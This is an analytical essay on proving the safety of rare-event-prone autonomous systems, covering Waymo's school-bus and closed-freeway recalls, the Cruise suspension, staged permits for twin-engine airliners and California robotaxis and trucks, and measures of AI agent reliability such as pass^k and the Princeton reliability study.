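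Simulation can turn one scenario into thousands by changing the speeds, distances and weather, but most of those variations are uneventful. DNV, a company that certifies the safety of industrial systems, points out that random testing may use nearly all its runs on safe cases, and asks whether testers can concentrate on the dangerous ones while still accounting for how rare they are.

Engineers can estimate the rate of a rare collision with far fewer simulations if they know which conditions cause it. Suppose a collision happens in one of every million encounters with a braking car, and only when a short gap coincides with hard braking, a combination that occurs once in 10,000 encounters. Ten thousand random simulations would almost certainly include no collision. If engineers run all 10,000 with a short gap and hard braking, they should see about 100 collisions. They can then multiply that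 1% by one in 10,000 to recover the true rate. But if collisions also happen when low sun dazzles the camera, and the engineers never varied the sun, their estimate will be too low no matter how many simulations they run.

Developers are automating this search. Kodiak uses an internal tool, BreakPoint, to look for unusual cases likely to end in a collision. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a similar effort that uses generative AI to find and correct rare failures. These tools should find many combinations that a person would overlook, but they can't find dangers that their simulators leave out.

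Track tests use a real car and real physics, so engineers can use them to check whether the simulator is accurate. Engineers can also stage events too dangerous to try in traffic. But track tests are slow and expensive, and Koopman objects that track testing, like simulation, "only tests things you have thought of". Driving on public roads reveals unexpected situations, but only at the pace calculated above.

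A developer can learn about rare situations faster by treating near misses as seriously as crashes, since near misses are more common. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a safety argument that relies on the company responding to each strange event before a similar one does harm. They add that the argument must account for surprises that happen at the same time. If a whole fleet meets the same new situation on the same night, the company has no time to learn from the first car.

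The remaining method doesn't require anyone to foresee the danger. A car that detects something unusual can slow down, stop or request advice from a person. However, Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they weren't trained for, so the car may not detect that anything is unusual.

Stopping can also cause trouble. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled and blocked traffic across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Remote staff can help one stuck car fairly quickly. But with about 70 agents for some 3,000 cars, if every car needed help at the same time and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait more than 20 minutes.

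### Passing stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers who meet a school bus showing its stop signals must stop and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on to clear the way.

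Each of these features was reasonable by itself, and the older one had not caused this behaviour before. No amount of driving with earlier software could have revealed the problem.

The first event that Waymo later traced to this cause happened on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet received the new software. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At the end of October, Waymo decided to release a correction ahead of its next regular update, and it sent the correction to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

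A week later, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about a letter from Austin's school district. The email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), notes that the district had documented 19 cases and wanted the cars to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall took no cars off the road because all of them already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

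The correction didn't end the problem. The Waymo that passed a school bus on a remote agent's wrong advice was driving in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the company had finished installing the correction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the scene in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first of the oncoming vehicles to stop. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

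On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. That could have happened even if incidents had become much less frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for about two months, while the corrected software and its successors had been on the road for nearly a year. Some cars clearly kept passing buses, though, and NHTSA wants to know why.

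The original fault may be gone, and others may have replaced it. The January case began with a person's mistake, which no change to the car's priorities would have prevented. Koopman suspects that, more generally, it may be hard to work out which new examples will correct a fault in a system that learns most of its driving from examples. He cites a Wired report that a school district tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses.

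Tech Brew (2026) points out that many robotaxi failures, including those around school buses, don't count as edge cases because the situations are relatively common. Koopman prefers to define an edge case as a situation missing from the training data, however often people encounter it. That definition is more useful to an engineer, but a company shouldn't be judged more leniently because it calls a bus outside a school an edge case.

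### Driving into closed freeway lanes

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the freeway failures began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when one Waymo drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. Then on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

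Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the report, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both. The second possibility resembles the school-bus fault, in which a sensible aim overrode a more important one. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

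*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo sent out another update, which *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes as meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A DMV spokesperson called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. The DMV also cited a Waymo that appeared to try to get round a highway patrol vehicle slowing traffic. The ban covers testing as well as passenger service, and will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

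Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) cites the DMV as saying that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, but the recall filing dates an entry by three cars to 9 November. If these are the same event, the date matters because cars that entered on the 5th hadn't yet received the latest update. Either way, the June update had failed to prevent the October entries.

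Waymo then stopped driving on all US freeways. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane recall had no final remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

The other recall concerned people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished correcting that fault on 6 November. Earlier in the year, it had also recalled cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and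 updated its maps as an interim remedy.

These failures may coexist with so few injuries because they all involve road that looks open but that the car shouldn't use. A car can avoid a pedestrian or a parked lorry by detecting a solid object and keeping clear of it. To respond correctly to a raised stop arm, a gap between cones, an officer's hand or a sheet of water, it has to understand why it shouldn't drive there.

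### Were the regulators right?

Waymo's defenders can argue that regulators are punishing odd behaviour that is easy to see. Waymo reported no collisions in either the school-bus or the closed-lane recall. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody proposed banning those makes of car. A human driver who enters a closed lane usually leaves no record, while a robotaxi company must report its mistakes to a federal agency. If bad publicity pushes passengers back into human-driven cars, more people may get hurt.

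The average already includes the harm from every rare situation the cars have met, so that harm doesn't need to be counted again. If Waymo's cars injured far fewer people over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have, then their odd mistakes on city streets caused fewer injuries than the cars prevented by avoiding ordinary mistakes.

That is a good argument for letting the cars keep driving on city streets. It is a weaker argument for freeways, because Waymo's published comparison leaves them out, so there was no good average there for the closed-lane failures to outweigh. California removed only the part of the operating domain where the cars kept failing, and passengers could still ride on streets where Waymo's record is strong. The restriction mostly made trips slower, so it looks proportionate.

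The absence of collisions is also weak evidence. The two closed-lane recalls list 24 entries, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. By the rule of three, 24 entries without a collision are compatible with a chance of collision as high as about one in eight, and several cars entered on the same nights, so these were fewer than 24 independent trials. The true chance is probably much lower, since the cars can still detect people and machinery in front of them. Koopman's comment on such cases is that luck doesn't hold as operations grow.

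People hardly ever drive between cones towards a construction crew unless they are drunk, distracted or lost. Because Waymo's cars share their software, one error can send seven of them into the same kind of danger in a day. The average may be no worse than if seven unrelated drivers had made the mistake in different months, but the shared error can make the worst night more dangerous, and the crew can't count on the next car behaving differently.

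This doesn't prove that Waymo enters closed lanes more often than people do. The state would presumably take away the licence of a person who did so 24 times in seven months, but Waymo's software drives about as far in a week as 300 Americans drive in a year. A fair comparison would need Waymo's freeway mileage and the rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses improperly, but the recall report doesn't include the figures.

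A single terrible event might hardly change the average either. If a Waymo had killed a construction worker in November, the company's published comparison wouldn't have counted the death, because it would have happened on a freeway. Even if the comparison had counted it, the number of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 95% to 93%. A regulator who watched only that number would have had little reason to act, even after the death.

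In both cases, the strongest evidence against Waymo is that the failure happened again after a fix. A new kind of mistake is forgivable in a machine that makes few mistakes, and new kinds will keep appearing if the long-tail argument is right. But a developer is supposed to be able to remove known mistakes. When they return, outsiders have reason to doubt how well the company understands the cause and to put less trust in its assurances about the next fix.

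It will be hard to prove that the next correction works. In the autumn there were 11 entries in 40 days. By the rule of three, about 11 days of freeway driving without an entry would show that this rate had fallen, but showing that it had fallen by nine-tenths would take nearly four months without one. Both estimates assume that entries are spread evenly over time, and they may not be. The November recall lists none before 1 October, so the June fix may have seemed to work for three months before entries resumed.

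## Proof before release or permission in stages?

Waymo can test its next freeway correction in simulation and on closed roads, but the failure of its June correction emerged only after about three months of real freeway driving. Regulators facing this problem can demand proof of safety before anyone is exposed to a machine, or they can permit limited exposure, expand it as the record improves, and withdraw permission if the record turns bad.

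People who want proof first can point out that the public bears the early risk, while the company has an incentive to be optimistic. If a regulator waits for a bad record before acting, someone has usually been hurt by then. Permission is also harder to withdraw once passengers and investors depend on it.

The case for stages is that much of the proof can't be gathered before release. Kalra and Paddock showed that test driving can't establish beforehand that autonomous cars have a lower death rate than human drivers have, and simulators include only the dangers that engineers put in. A strict demand for proof may therefore amount to a ban, or encourage companies to present weak evidence as proof. Even the IDx-DR trial exposed patients to the program before the FDA approved it, although they had agreed to take part.

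### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

Permission in stages has worked best for airliners with two engines. If one engine stops, the airplane must reach an airport on the remaining engine, so the danger grows with its distance from an airport. Under the FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008), a two-engine airliner needs special approval if its planned route takes it more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport at its one-engine speed.

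Beginning in 1985, the FAA let airlines fly certain twins farther out under a programme that it controlled and monitored, as the agency recounted in the Federal Register (2003). The limit was 120 minutes at first, and the FAA added a 180-minute step in 1988. To qualify by service record under FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, a combination of airplane and engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of use around the world. The manufacturer must also show that its engines shut down in flight rarely enough, on average over 12 months:

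| Longest permitted diversion | Most shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Rough chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 after fixes | 10 in a billion, falling to 1.6 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 in a billion |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 in a billion (for 330 minutes) |

The last column is a simple estimate, not part of the rule. If each engine stops $r$ times per hour, one of the two stops about $2r$ times per hour. The other must then fail during the $T$ hours of the diversion, so the rate of losing both is

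$$2r \times rT = 2r^2T$$

Longer diversions give the second engine more time to fail, but the stricter limits on engine shutdown rates roughly cancel that out. After the first step, the results are close to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They are pessimistic in one way, because they are based on an airplane that is always as far from an airport as the rules allow.

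A manufacturer with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get 120-minute approval only by listing fixes that should bring it down to 0.02. Once airlines have made those fixes, the world fleet's rate must stay at or below 0.02, according to the federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. The approval therefore depends on a rate that the FAA keeps checking.

This worked because engine shutdowns are common enough to count, and a single one rarely hurts anyone. Defense Daily calculated that, at the strictest rate, a twin-engine jet making eight-hour flights would have one about every 6,200 flights. Airlines could also build up an engine's record on routes that never went far from an airport. That record still applied at the next stage, because an engine works in much the same way over Kansas as over the Pacific.

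Even without a shutdown, the required 250,000 engine-hours wouldn't quite establish the strictest rate with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, they would show only that the shutdown rate is below 0.012 per 1,000 hours. The FAA compares the observed average with the limit and doesn't require 95% confidence. Continued monitoring makes this more reasonable, since a rate that was low by luck should rise as the hours accumulate.

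Shutdown rates are also a poor measure of the risk from anything that stops both engines. In August 2001 an Air Transat twin-engine jet leaked fuel over the Atlantic until both engines stopped. The pilots glided to the Azores, and everyone survived. The FAA now requires a warning when too little fuel remains to reach the destination, and the warning has to allow for leaks. In 2018, the agency cut the diversion limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140 because compressor blades were cracking in one type of engine. If one engine failed, running the other hard for hours could have made its blades more likely to fail. That was a good use of staged permission, since the airplanes kept flying under the shorter limit and the FAA acted before anyone lost both engines.

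Service experience eventually let manufacturers prove more in advance. In 1995 the Boeing 777 received 180-minute approval before it carried a paying passenger. Manufacturers who take this route must show how they have fixed relevant problems from their earlier airplanes. They run the engine through a long test and take it apart to look for damage, then fly maximum-length diversions on one engine. A third route combines most of that testing with only 15,000 engine-hours of service. According to Boeing (2015), the FAA's later rules allow approved twin-engine airplanes to fly between almost any two points on earth. The rules also extend many of the same protections to passenger airplanes with three or four engines that fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

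### California's permit ladder

California applies the staged approach to roads. Under the rules it adopted in April 2026, a company first tests with a driver in the seat, then without one, and only then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets these minimum distances on public roads:

| | Cars | Trucks over 10,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
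| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Further testing before a major expansion | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of the miles in each testing phase in other states if they give California the same reports on those miles. At least 100,000 must be in California, as CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* also explains. Some of Aurora's driverless miles in Texas may therefore count. The California DMV rules for testing require a company, before it starts these phases, to test under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it wants to use.

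Driving these distances can't prove that a car is safe. Where Waymo operates, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A driverless car ten times as dangerous would average about 1.9 in 50,000 miles, with an 85% chance of at least one. The driverless stage can therefore catch a terrible system after about two injury crashes, whereas the same system would cause about 150 in a week of driving at Waymo's present scale. The stage is much worse at catching a mediocre system, because a car twice as dangerous as human drivers would have a 69% chance of finishing it without an injury crash.

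For trucks, 500,000 driverless miles is only slightly more than Aurora had driven by June, and almost nothing could be learned about fatal crashes from that record. The state therefore also requires a safety case covering equipment failures, dangers that arise when nothing has broken, the behaviour of the AI, security and daily operations. DMV officials may bring in outside experts to review it. They can approve deployment only if they are satisfied that the system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't quantify. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's utilities commission, which the new rules left unchanged, according to Covington.

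Driverless trucks face tighter limits on where they can go. They have to keep to specified routes, and they generally can't use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less except on a direct route between places such as depots. They also can't carry oversize loads or liquids in bulk. These limits are sensible for a first stage because they keep the heaviest vehicles off most residential streets and exclude the most dangerous cargo.

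### The first truck permits and the Teamsters' lawsuit

California banned heavy-duty automated vehicles until April 2026. In 2023, its governor vetoed a bill meant to keep driverless heavy trucks off the roads, according to Mishra (2026) in *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test automated heavy trucks there in August 2026, Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. The permits require a safety driver behind the wheel, and Kodiak started with a handful of trucks, mostly around its Mountain View office.

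Days earlier, on 5 August, the Teamsters union had asked a state court to strike down the rules, mostly on procedural grounds. The union says that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless trucks, and didn't properly weigh the danger to other people on the road. Teamsters California (2026) presented the suit as protecting the public, but the union also told the court that the rules were "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*.

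The union's interest in those jobs doesn't make its safety complaint wrong, but the complaint would be stronger if the trucks were about to run without drivers. Both companies still have to complete the first stage in California, and the DMV can stop them before the second. Staged permits don't address the union's economic complaint, because they are designed to reveal whether a truck crashes too often, and even a perfect safety record wouldn't protect a driver's job.

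### Where US law requires no proof

US federal law doesn't require a company to prove that its automated vehicles drive safely before it puts them on the road. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard tests whether the software can drive. A company may need an exemption to leave out equipment the standards require. Otherwise, NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are on the road, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. The federal transport department was still updating its rules for automated vehicles in October 2026 (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*).

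The states can therefore decide how much evidence to demand, and their requirements differ greatly. Aurora launched its trucks in Texas without needing approval, but a state law passed in 2025 now requires companies to obtain authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially. An applicant must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails, and must supply a plan for police and firefighters. Texas sets no minimum test distance, but it can suspend the authorisation of a company whose vehicles endanger the public.

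Texas relies mainly on companies' assurances before release and on its own power to intervene later, and has attracted much more truck testing as a result. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts progress in Texas with the situation in California, where heavy trucks remained effectively barred. California may benefit from the Texas testing, since companies can bring most of their test miles from there. Its decisions will then rest partly on evidence from trucks that shared Texas highways with the public.

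### How Cruise lost its permission

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, shows how quickly regulators can scale back a permission granted in stages. In August 2023 it won approval to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. About a week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, which it did.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

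The human driver started the crash, but the dragging was the machine's error. Almost any human driver who had just hit someone would have known to stay put until they knew where the person was. The error was also a good example of a long-tail failure, because pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a minor crash.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. Its reasons included the danger of the vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information. Officials said that when they met the company the day after the crash, they saw video only up to the first stop, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate later found that its staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. Staff who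 knew about the dragging hadn't pointed it out. The lawyers did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators. But in November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The DMV was right to treat Cruise's omission as seriously as the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software, but that couldn't restore the DMV's confidence in everything else the company had told it. A regulator that widens permission as the record improves depends on the company for most of that record. If the company leaves out the worst part of its worst crash, the regulator has reason to suspect that the company's reports of smaller crashes are also incomplete.

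General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. This was a severe punishment for a first serious failure to be candid, but a lighter one would have given other companies more reason to risk submitting an incomplete report. Under the 2026 rules, the California DMV can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information.

Those rules also give officials more choices when a company has been open about a problem. Officials can reduce the fleet, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten the hours or require a person in the vehicle again. In 2023 the regulations allowed the DMV only to suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet. In November 2026 it could bar Waymo from freeways and leave the rest of its service running.

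### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying permission in stages in medicine. In a pilot that began in January 2026, the state relaxed its usual rules so that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for common long-term conditions. The AI can't renew some medicines, including painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review a set number of renewals in each class of medicine before the AI may renew medicines in that class without a doctor approving each one.

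Taking one drug class at a time is a good idea, because an AI that renews blood pressure tablets correctly may still overlook a dangerous interaction with a blood thinner. A doctor can catch mistakes in the first patients' renewals, much as a test driver can take over from a car. Most of the risk falls on later patients, after the doctor steps back, and by then the state has only the reviewed cases as evidence.

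Suppose that doctors checked 300 renewals in one class and found no serious mistake. By the rule of three, the rate would be below about 1%. If the AI then renewed 50,000 prescriptions in that class, up to about 500 could still contain a serious mistake. As with eye screening, doctors would need to keep checking a sample, because patients may not notice a mistake for months.

How often doctors agree with the AI is an imperfect measure of its reliability. Most prescription renewals are routine, so a program that approved every request might agree with doctors nearly all the time. Cases where a doctor would have refused or changed the prescription are more informative, but a few hundred renewals may include very few of them.

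### Who agrees to the early risk

A patient in Utah can choose to see a doctor instead, and a passenger in an early robotaxi chose to ride in it, though probably without knowing much about its failure rate. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged had made no such choice.

California gives bystanders only an indirect say. Companies have to notify local authorities of the roads, dates and hours of a planned deployment but don't need their agreement. For driverless deployment, the DMV also has to give public notice and wait 30 days before approving the application. Companies that test must be able to pay up to $5 million in damages, which helps people who have been injured but doesn't give them a say beforehand.

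It would be impractical to get consent from everyone who might cross a road, and nobody asks pedestrians before giving a teenager a driving licence. But learner drivers are only partly comparable to autonomous cars. Society accepts them because every driver has to learn, and no driving school can profit from a pupil's crash the way a company can profit everywhere from software improved after early crashes in one city.

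The early risk is easier to justify if it is small, if the people who bear it are likely to benefit, and if someone they elected can stop the experiment. Twin-engine flights kept the early risk small. California's staged permits do this fairly well for cars, since 50,000 miles is a very short distance for a fleet, but less well for heavy trucks, where a single mistake can kill several people. Texas gives residents a way to stop a dangerous fleet but doesn't require fleets to start small.

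### Whether new software resets the record

Permission in stages also depends on the machine on the road being the same one that produced the record. Airliner approvals apply to a particular combination of airplane and engine in a documented configuration. California requires a company to get new approval before its deployed fleet operates on a new type of road, in a new area, at different hours, with a different vehicle model or at a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. The list doesn't include software changes, so a company can change how its cars predict what other drivers will do without new approval.

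That gap is serious because the update that led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses changed none of the things on California's list. Companies must give each vehicle's software version when they apply for a testing permit, and they can lose a deployment permit for adding automated functions they didn't disclose. But neither rule clearly covers a new version that does the same job differently.

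Requiring every update to repeat the 50,000-mile minimum would be a poor solution. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so its full fleet could cover that distance in about two hours. A newcomer with ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need 50 days. The requirement would therefore delay the newcomer, which has the least evidence to offer, but hardly affect Waymo, whose mistakes can spread fastest. It also wouldn't catch many faults, since the school-bus error took about a week to appear even with most of the fleet running the new software.

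It would make more sense for the evidence required to depend on what changed. A map correction might need no new evidence, while a new method of predicting other drivers might need an updated safety case and a gradual release, starting with a small part of the fleet. The FDA's change control plans already work somewhat like this for medical software. But it is hard to decide in advance which changes are important. The engineers who wrote the school-bus update presumably didn't expect it to change how the cars behaved around school buses.

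### What regulators can see

California's DMV collects more data than before and can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. These powers are strong if officials learn of the hazard in time.

Most of the information still comes from the companies, which also certify that their own tests show the vehicles to be safe. Cruise's omission came to light because another agency had the full video. Austin's school district documented many of the cases in which Waymo's cars passed buses. Under California DMV rules, police can now send a company a formal notice when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law, which gives the state evidence that doesn't come from the company. These notices may be one of the most useful parts of the new system, although police will see only a small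 share of what the cars do.

Oddly, the permits also put the burden of proof on officials once a company has permission to run a large commercial fleet. A testing permit expires after two years, and the company has to apply again, but a deployment permit has no expiry date, so officials have to find a reason to stop the fleet. Airliner engines have to stay below a published shutdown rate for as long as they fly far from land. California could set a similar limit for robotaxi fleets, at least for injury crashes, which happen often enough for a rate to be measured.

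## How reliable AI agents have proved in tests and in use

Regulators can hold airliner engines to a shutdown rate because airlines record both shutdowns and hours of operation. Developers of AI agents usually publish a benchmark score instead, which is an average result on a fixed set of tasks. For example, OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer.

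The agent's failure rate in everyday use may differ from the 27.4% measured on the benchmark. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that today's models find hard, so an agent may do better on routine office work. But they also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out. An agent may therefore do worse on messier work. A simple success rate also treats a mistyped date and an emptied folder as equal failures, and it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed if it tried the same task again.

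### One success or every success

Suppose an agent has the same chance $p$ of completing a task each time it tries, and the tries are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, while its chance of succeeding every time is $p^k$. Researchers call these pass@k and pass^k. With five tries, they are very different:

| Success rate per try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
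|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The middle column matters when someone can easily check the answers and keep a good one, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. The last column is the relevant one for an agent that issues refunds without supervision, because each wrong refund goes to a real customer.

Agents with the same average score can differ widely in how consistently they complete tasks. An agent that always completes 70 tasks out of 100 and never completes the other 30 scores 70%, and so does an agent that has a 70% chance of completing each task. The first succeeds five times out of five on 70% of the tasks, the second on only 17%. If Astra's 72.6% is an average success rate, Astra could succeed five times in a row on anything from 20% to 73% of the tasks.

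Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore completed about two-thirds of the tasks at least once, but only about a third every time.

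### Errors over many steps

The same arithmetic applies to a single task with many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes only about 37% of hundred-step tasks without an error. To complete 99% of them without an error, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

An agent that noticed and repaired half its errors would instead complete about 61% of the tasks, and one that repaired nine in ten would complete about 90%. Some errors can't be repaired, such as an email already sent to the wrong person.

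Even these figures can be too optimistic, because an agent that misreads the request may carry out the next 99 steps perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions.

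People also depend heavily on correcting their mistakes. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay from 2022, estimates that if American drivers make 100 decisions per mile, they make a fatal one about once in 10 billion. The essay rightly distinguishes average performance, which benchmarks measure, from the worst-case performance that driving demands. But its figure counts only fatal decisions. Drivers make many other bad ones and correct most of them before anything happens, and wide lanes, good brakes and other drivers help. An agent with direct access to a company's database may have much less room for error.

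### The Princeton study

The most systematic attempt to measure the reliability of agents borrows directly from aviation and other safety-critical fields. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divided reliability into four parts:

| Dimension | What it means for an agent | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It gets similar results in similar ways each time | Five runs of every task |
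| Robustness | It copes with small changes and faults | Reworded requests, altered data formats, tools that failed |
| Predictability | Its stated confidence matches its results | Asking it afterwards how confident it was |
| Safety | It breaks few rules, and does little harm when it does | A language model reviewed its actions |

The researchers, all at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the Princeton group used the other 26.

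The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over that time accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often did not complete it on every attempt. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task.

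Most agents performed well even when researchers made the agents' tools fail, but many were sensitive to how a request was worded. A customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and an agent that handles only one of these correctly isn't ready to work alone. The latest models were generally a little less sensitive to wording.

The results for predictability matter most for unsupervised work. Recent models had become better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that completes 80% of its tasks and gives its confidence as 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, and its owner still can't tell which fifth of the work to check. Recent models hadn't consistently become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and on GAIA some of the newest were worse at it than earlier ones.

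Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the researchers defined consistency. An agent that succeeds at a task with frequency $p$ gets a score of

$$(2p-1)^2$$

for that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it four times in five therefore falls from 1 to 0.36, although most people would prefer the improved agent. The definition has some logic, since an owner can learn never to assign a task that always fails. But a low consistency score may mean that a model has begun to succeed at harder work. This can't explain the sensitivity to wording or the poor warning of failure, which are problems however the researchers score consistency.

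On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Princeton University researchers found that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. They left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still score well on average.

Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, with each violation rated 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). Four low-severity violations therefore count as much as one high-severity violation. In aviation, the permitted rate for a minor failure is a million times the rate for a catastrophic one. Because the severity scale runs only from 0.25 to 1, the score can be used to compare models but not to judge whether any of them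 is safe enough to hold a company's payment details.

The sample was also too small to reveal rare disasters. Even if none of the 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each) had included a severe violation, and all the runs had been independent, the rule of three would only put the rate of severe violations below about 2.3%.

The newest models in the study included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, so the study is better evidence of how reliability had developed by mid-2026 than of how reliable the best agents are now.

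### METR's time horizons

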